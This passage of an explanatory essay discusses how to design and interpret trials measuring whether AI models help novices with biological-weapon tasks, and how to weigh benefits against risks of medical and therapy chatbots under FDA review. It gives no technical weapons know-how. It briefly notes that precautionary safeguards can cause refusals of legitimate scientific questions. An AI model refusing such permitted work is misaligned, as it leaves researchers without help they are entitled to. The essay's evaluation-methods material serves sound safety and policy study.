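If a misuse trial finds no significant effect, a developer may cite the result as reassurance and a reason to release the model. Faults that hide an effect therefore favour the product. These faults include too few participants, poorly motivated volunteers, poor training in the use of AI, and contamination of the internet-only group. In a trial of a medical assistant, the same faults would count against the product, because investigators must show a significant benefit before a cautious hospital will buy it.

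A small trial can reassure people even when the assistant does help users do harm. If ten volunteers use an assistant and none produces a workable plan, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. A developer that wanted a reassuring result would therefore have no reason to recruit more volunteers.

For this reason, the upper end of the interval matters more than the estimate or the p-value. As in a non-inferiority test, investigators can set a limit beforehand, here on acceptable uplift. The Active Site trial would have passed with a limit of three times the internet-only success rate, but failed with a limit of twice that rate. Hong and colleagues set no such limit, though they note that, under their model, an effect above 2.6 times is unlikely for a typical task.

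Even the upper end describes an average novice. People in the AI arm varied greatly in how much they used the models, and an attack needs only one capable person, so Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case. However, on the one task with enough successes to check, people who used AI more did not do significantly better, so heavy use alone may not make someone that capable.

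The reversal also means that weak evidence of danger can justify a precaution, even though evidence of benefit that weak would not justify a sale. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's small planning trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Precautions also have drawbacks, such as refusals to answer legitimate scientific questions, and any weighing of risk against benefit should include them.

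### The case for describing instead of testing

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis tests make no sense in these studies, because volunteers differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a single yes-or-no verdict to be useful. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how the AI changes what they do.

In their pilot, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A p-value would not have revealed this error. The pilot also suggested having models decline to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment as a safeguard.

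The proposal is persuasive about what to record, but not about giving up on estimates. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs some idea of how large the effect could be, which a list of mistakes cannot provide. Volunteers differ, but a study can still estimate the effect by recruiting more of them and randomising, as Active Site did. Its step-by-step records are as useful as its main result.

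Statistical power still matters when choosing the size of a study. If successes occur about 1% of the time, the rule of three implies that a treatment group needs about 300 people to have a 95% chance of producing even one. One proposed rule suggests a group of only about 100 when a dedicated attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, on the reasoning that this is enough for investigators to see successes that occur about 1% of the time.

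### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the Active Site results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Complete the core tasks with internet only | Complete them with AI |
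|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The trial was too small to measure the effect precisely but large enough to contradict these expectations. The confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about 2% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' forecast of 16%. The whole group's median forecasts imply a gain of 15 percentage points, about twice the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference.

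Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and answered again. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly, but by their own count 26 did so, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs.

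A small revision is reasonable because laboratory skill is only one factor in whether an outbreak happens, and the trial tested only novices using 2025 models. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, so the trial may not have been their only reason to revise.

They also said that a stronger result in a later trial, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without, would raise their median estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in 2030.

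### Novices or experts

Some critics think the trial studied the wrong people. Someone with biological training can ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer, so a model may help that person well before it helps a novice. If so, a developer that waits for novices to succeed will notice the danger late. Some past attackers were not novices. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

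The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, but a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would contain 0.2 on average. Novices could therefore pose more total risk than experts even if each novice were far less likely to succeed. Which group matters more depends on how much AI helps each, so testing only one group can't settle the question.

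Trials of experts are harder to run. A researcher who helped run the Active Site trial wrote in a METR post on its lessons that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success in original research is difficult to define. Experts also vary more than beginners, so chance can produce unequal groups. One remedy is to have each expert do one task with AI and another of similar difficulty without it, with half using AI first. This removes differences between people from the comparison but relies on the tasks being equally hard.

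### Cost and release schedules

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. By comparison, the METR post estimates that two well-known sets of biology questions for models cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and it concludes that skilled staff are scarcer than money. A trial large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate would cost more, but not proportionally more, because most of the costs are fixed.

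Time is the greater difficulty, because developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The post proposes separate trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on every model still predict what people can do.

Under this plan, some models will reach the public before a trial has covered models like them. The post calls this tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten safeguards later. Neither condition is certain, and a developer that publishes a model's weights (the files needed to run it) cannot take them back. The post also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because filters that block dangerous biological requests take months to develop.

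### What developers report

Outsiders rarely see enough detail to judge a company's misuse tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. It mainly covers tests of the model alone and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, but several of its questions apply directly to both:

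- What threat does the test address, and what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability?
- Which version of the model did the testers use, and which safeguards were active?
- How uncertain are the results, and who provided the human comparison?
- What evidence would overturn the conclusion, and did the developer register this in advance?
- How long did staff have to interpret the results before release, and did anyone disagree?

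Stating beforehand what results would rule out a capability is the most valuable of these for a misuse trial, because it prevents a developer from treating any null result as reassurance. The question about safeguards matters almost as much, because if a model refuses to help during the trial, finding no uplift shows only that the refusals worked on those participants, and the model may still have the knowledge. When details are too dangerous to publish, the standard recommends that developers show them to an independent body and publish its statement.

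Some developers now test experts on written tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic reported two uplift trials in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and the other on a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, the participants were biologists with doctorate-level training but no weapons expertise. No participant produced a plan for the catastrophic scenario that graders considered both credible and greatly improved by the model.

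*RSP Evaluations*, a companion summary, reports that participants' virology protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. None of the protocols was complete. The lower average may mean that Mythos Preview gives more dangerous help. However, the average with the still older Opus 4.5 was 5.6, also lower than with Opus 4.6, so differences of about one failure may reflect the participants as much as the model. Comparing models also doesn't show how much any of them helps people beyond what they could do with the internet alone.

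By June, the evidence had become harder to interpret. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that, for known weapons, Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can help people with basic technical training. It urges the company to run larger evaluations with people and commission independent risk assessments. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models.

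## Weighing measured benefit against measured risk

A benefit-risk assessment is a structured comparison of measured gains and harms that states how much weight each gets. The comparison is simplest when the same people stand to gain and to be harmed. For example, when a clinician uses an assistant, it might prevent a missed diagnosis or lead to a wrong prescription for the same patient.

### Numbers needed to treat and to harm

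Doctors often express a benefit as the number needed to treat (NNT), the average number of people who must receive a treatment to prevent one bad outcome. It equals 1 divided by the risk difference. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the adjusted estimate was 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so the NNT is 1 / 0.005 = 200. The number needed to harm (NNH) is the same calculation for a bad outcome that the treatment causes. If the assistant also caused one serious drug reaction per 1,000 patients, the NNH would be 1,000.

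The number needed to treat (NNT) and the number needed to harm (NNH) both depend on the comparator and the follow-up period, which in the Kenyan study were ordinary care and 14 days. They are also awkward when the evidence is weak. Agweyu and colleagues give a 95% credible interval from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. The NNT is 77 at the favourable end, grows without limit as the effect approaches zero, and becomes an NNH of 1,000 at the unfavourable end. Events per 1,000 patients are easier to work with because one can add and subtract them.

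### Net benefit and its weights

Suppose an assistant prevents B bad outcomes per 1,000 patients and causes H harms of another kind. Then

net benefit = B − w × H,

where w is the weight of the harm, meaning how many of the prevented outcomes count as much as one harm. If there are several kinds of gain and harm, each gets its own weight, and the net benefit is the sum of the weighted gains minus the sum of the weighted harms. A trial can estimate B and H, but somebody has to choose w.

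Patients can help choose w, the weight given to a harm relative to a benefit. In a preference study, researchers ask people to pick between imaginary treatments with different benefits and risks. If people care as much about avoiding one drug reaction as about avoiding four treatment failures, w is 4. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, considers such preferences if researchers collect them in a structured, scientific way. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) adds that patients, caregivers and clinicians may judge the same device differently, so w depends partly on whom researchers ask.

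An expert panel is quicker and can assess harms that most patients have never heard of, but its members do not bear the consequences. Health economists often use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) instead. They multiply time by a quality score, usually based on surveys of the public, in which 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Suppose a treatment failure leaves a patient at a quality of 0.7 instead of 0.9 for two weeks, a loss of 0.2 × 2/52 = 0.0077 QALYs. A drug reaction that leaves the patient at 0.5 instead of 0.9 for three months is a loss of 0.1 QALYs, 13 times as much. A death that takes away 30 years at 0.9 is a loss of 27 QALYs, about 3,500 times as much as the treatment failure.

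By that measure, one extra death per 700,000 patients would cancel the benefit of preventing 5 such failures per 1,000. Critics also object that an extra year of life counts for fewer QALYs when the person has a lasting disability.

### The Kenyan estimate with an added harm

Reviewers in Kenya attributed no serious harm to AI Consult. The table shows what its net benefit, in treatment failures prevented, would be if it had caused one drug reaction per 1,000 patients, as the weight of that reaction rises from 1 to 10. The calculation in the last column assumes that the uncertainty about the benefit follows a bell curve and that the harm is known exactly.

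| Weight of the harm | Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 95% interval | Chance that the net benefit is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | −2 to +12 | About 85% |
| 2 | +3 | −3 to +11 | About 80% |
| 5 | 0 | −6 to +8 | About 50% |
| 10 | −5 | −11 to +3 | About 10% |

The best estimate changes from net benefit to net harm when the reaction is weighted as five times as bad as a treatment failure, which is the NNH divided by the NNT (1,000 / 200). Someone who considers the reaction three times as bad and someone who considers it eight times as bad would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

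Neither would have firm evidence, because the interval includes zero for every weight in the table. Changing the weight moves the interval without narrowing it. The interval is entirely negative only at weights above 13, and it is never entirely positive, even when the harm is given zero weight.

In a real assessment, the harm would be uncertain too. A rate of 1 per 1,000 might come from five reactions among 5,000 patients, and the true rate could then plausibly be about 0.3 to 2.3 per 1,000. Even if the benefit were exactly 5, the weight at which the verdict changes could be anywhere from about 2 to 15. A high weight also magnifies the uncertainty about the harm. At a weight of 10, the width of the interval for the net benefit grows from 14 failures per 1,000 to about 22.

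The choice of estimate can matter more than the choice of weight. In the Kenya trial, the unadjusted rates give 1.5 more failures per 1,000 with AI Consult, which makes the net benefit negative at every weight. A good assessment therefore reports the result for a range of weights and for each defensible analysis of the trial.

### When other people bear the risk

Someone who uses an assistant can accept its risks or stop using it. The people whom an attacker might harm with the same assistant have no such choice, and may get nothing in return. A simple formula for that risk is

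expected misuse harm = attempts × added probability of success × damage per success.

The added probability is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the assistant minus the chance without it. Suppose ten groups a year try to start an epidemic, an assistant raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and a success kills 100,000 people. The expected added harm is 10 × 0.0001 × 100,000 = 100 deaths a year.

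With ten attempts a year, an assistant that also saves 200 lives a year through better medical advice does more good than harm on average. With 30 attempts, it does more harm, and nobody knows the number of attempts that precisely. Observing the assistant in use would not soon settle the question either, because with ten attempts a year it adds an average of one epidemic per 1,000 years and has a 99% chance of causing none in its first decade.

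A trial can help estimate only how much an assistant raises the probability that an attempt succeeds. Volunteers attempt the task because investigators ask them to, so a trial can't show how many attackers there are or whether an assistant would lead more people to try. Trials use harmless materials, so estimates of damage must come from history or from models of how a disease spreads. History is a poor guide if a few attacks cause most of the damage. Suppose that 99 in 100 successful attacks kill ten people and the other one kills a million. The average is about 10,000 deaths per successful attack, but there is an 82% chance that a record of 20 such attacks would include none that killed a million.

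Even the added probability is impractical to measure when success is very rare. To distinguish a success rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 with 80% power, a trial would need about 235,000 people per arm. If 1,000 people used the assistant and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. In the example, that rate would mean 3,000 expected deaths a year, 30 times the true figure.

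Investigators can learn more by measuring each step separately. If an attack takes five steps, and an assistant raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all five rises from 3.1% to 7.8%. A trial with about 385 people per arm could detect the change in a single step. But multiplying the five chances assumes that people who complete one step are no more likely than others to complete the next, and a skilled attacker would probably be good at most of them.

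According to METR's post on the Active Site biology trial, trials may underestimate the danger because other people may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Each trial also directly addresses only one kind of threat. The post therefore recommends that policymakers treat trials as one source of evidence among several.

As with benefit, withholding one assistant changes little if a rival offers attackers the same help.

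### Rules for deciding under uncertainty

One approach is to release an assistant whenever its expected net benefit is positive, however wide the interval. Over many decisions, this gives the best average result, provided the estimates are unbiased. With a weight of 1, the Kenyan example has a net benefit of 4 per 1,000, equivalent to preventing 1,600 treatment failures a year across Penda's 400,000 visits. Adopting the assistant might be a mistake, but the loss from that possibility, averaged over the bell curve, is only about 95 failures a year.

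At a weight of 5, the expected gain is zero and the expected loss from choosing wrongly is about 570 failures a year, whichever choice Penda makes. Another trial would be most useful at this weight because it could prevent the largest loss.

Estimates are often biased. Small trials that find a benefit are more likely to be noticed, and their estimates of it tend to be too high. Deciding by average outcomes also treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths as no worse than 100 certain deaths. Many people would disagree, because a society may recover much more easily from 100 deaths than from 100,000.

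A stricter rule requires the developer to rule out harm beyond a set margin before release, as in a non-inferiority test. This puts the burden of proof on the company that profits from the product. With a weight of 1, the Kenyan interval extends to a net loss of 2 per 1,000, so AI Consult would pass with a margin of 3 per 1,000 and fail with a margin of 1.

The main objection is that the trials would be too large and slow. Ruling out one extra hospital admission or death per 1,000 patients would take more than 60,000 patients per arm, and the model might be obsolete before the trial ended. No trial could rule out the rarest kinds of misuse, so a strict version of the rule would block every capable model. Regulators could instead set a margin on something measurable, such as how much an assistant raises novices' success rate at a laboratory task, but they would still have to judge what that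 increase implies about real attacks.

Another option, proposed in the METR post, is to release models reversibly and run periodic trials, with developers tightening safeguards if a trial reveals a danger. For periods when policymakers need constant evidence, the post suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out.

Reversing a release can be hard because patients may have come to depend on a chatbot, and a clinic may have cut the service it replaced. At FDA's November 2025 public meeting on generative AI for mental health, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen criticised the agency for too often approving products first and evaluating problems later. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), he also warned that companies could use an authorisation as a defence against people their products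 had harmed. Another speaker, Diana Zuckerman, thought it nearly impossible to evaluate constantly changing products, especially with FDA's limited resources.

Being able to reverse a release helps when harms are frequent enough to notice and mild enough to repair. It offers little protection against a rare catastrophe, because the catastrophe may be the first sign of a problem.

### The cost of withholding an assistant

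Caution can also harm people. If AI Consult prevents 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, Penda's patients have 2,000 more failures each year without it. This argument against caution is strongest where patients would otherwise get no care. According to FDA's executive summary, 57.8 million American adults have a diagnosed mental illness, and many of them do not get consistent treatment.

Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, told the meeting not to expect perfection. He compared therapy chatbots with self-driving cars, which are judged against human drivers. People who can't get a purpose-built therapy chatbot may turn to a general one that may never have been tested as a treatment.

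The counterargument is that an unproven benefit does not count as a loss when regulators withhold a product. If the product does not work, patients lose nothing, and they gain if it would have replaced something that does. Brooke Trainum, a policy director at a professional association, told the meeting that no high-quality evidence shows that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment, and warned that it could divert people from proven treatments.

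Her first claim is too strong if it dismisses the Therabot trial. That trial was randomised, though it compared the chatbot only with a waiting list. Kaul and Khurshid give a more general reason for doubt, that better predictions do not always lead to better treatment.

Both sides are partly right, because an unproven benefit should count for less than its claimed size but more than zero. Suppose a developer claims that its assistant prevents 10 failures per 1,000 patients. If one in five assistants with similar evidence has worked as claimed and the others have had no effect, the expected benefit is 2 per 1,000. If some of the others have done harm, the expected benefit is smaller. Unproven harms should be discounted in the same way. The discount is hard to choose because few assistants have been through trials with clinical endpoints.

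Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on what people learn in the meantime. A three-month delay may be worthwhile if a trial under way could change the decision. An open-ended delay with no study in progress deprives patients of any benefit the assistant would have had, without producing new evidence.

### How the FDA weighs benefit and risk

The FDA weighs benefit against risk by judgement rather than a fixed formula. It sorts devices into three classes by risk and generally exempts the lowest-risk ones from review before sale. A low- or moderate-risk device can reach the market if its maker shows that it is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA has a separate route, called De Novo, for new kinds of device at that level of risk. Makers of high-risk devices must show that they are safe and effective without relying on comparison to an earlier product.

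For mental health software, the balance of benefit and risk depends on the condition it is meant for, whether it replaces or supplements other care, whether patients need a prescription, and how closely a clinician is involved. Trials typically compare the software with an inactive imitation or another active treatment, because many participants improve on a placebo. The two arms should differ only in the therapeutic element, which is a much harder test than comparison with a waiting list. The FDA also weighs how much evidence to require before sale against how much manufacturers can collect afterwards.

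This process covers only software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition. General chatbots and wellness apps usually fall outside it, even if people use them for therapy. Zuckerman called the distinction flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The distinction also means strict rules for therapy devices could push people towards unreviewed products.

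### The November 2025 meeting

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical product the committee discussed, a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The patient in the scenario had consistently refused therapy but was willing to try the software. FDA asked what evidence would show that the benefits outweighed the risks, then extended the product in stages.

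| Use | Committee's view of the risk | Evidence and safeguards it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| On prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Substantial, alongside better access to care | Better comparators than a waiting list; measures of daily functioning and missed crises; clinician oversight at first |
| Without prescription, for people already diagnosed | Significantly higher; acceptable, if at all, only for mild depression | Results as good as with supervision; a check on the diagnosis; long-term safety data |
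| Without prescription, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Substantially greater | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; extensive randomised trials; a way to stop or call for help |
| The same, for several conditions | Highest of all | A very high standard of proof, after long-term research |
| For children and adolescents | Substantially greater than for adults | Large trials run by specialists; continuous clinician oversight |

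A waiting list would not show whether a simpler product might do as well. This supports the committee's doubts about waiting lists, even though the patient in the scenario would otherwise have had no therapy.

The committee wanted stronger evidence as human supervision decreased, which is sensible because fewer people would be there to catch errors. But neither summary records how many missed crises per 1,000 users would be acceptable, or how to weigh a missed crisis against an improvement in depression. Two reviewers could therefore agree on all the evidence and still reach opposite conclusions.

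Members also worried that underserved people might get chatbots while others got human care. A single net-benefit figure would hide this disparity because it adds up gains and harms without showing who receives them.

### What FDA has done since

The FDA does not appear to have authorised such a product since the November meeting. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, checked the agency's list of 1,614 AI-enabled devices on 29 September and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen also writes that nothing public followed the meeting, but the FDA has since taken two relevant steps.

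In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds, with comments due by 19 October. Its introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a change of policy. But Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

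Politics may affect how much uncertainty FDA accepts. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) describes the agency as wary of software that leads people to forgo professional care, while the White House favors lighter regulation in its March 2026 policy framework.

FDA's TEMPO pilot already lets selected manufacturers offer digital health devices without first getting authorisation, within a payment programme linked to Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. In return, the manufacturers collect and report data on how the devices perform. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), which named the first company in July, states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for their uses in the pilot.

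The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that the pilot now has four participants. One is Limbic, a London company whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone under a clinician's oversight. Medicare patients in the payment programme are eligible if they have clinically significant depression or anxiety, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Limbic will collect data on outcomes, safety and how patients use the service.

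The clinician's oversight and the restricted group of patients limit the risk, but FDA's announcement does not mention a comparison group. Without one, the pilot could reveal faults in the service but not how much it helps. Limbic could create such a group by admitting eligible patients in random order.
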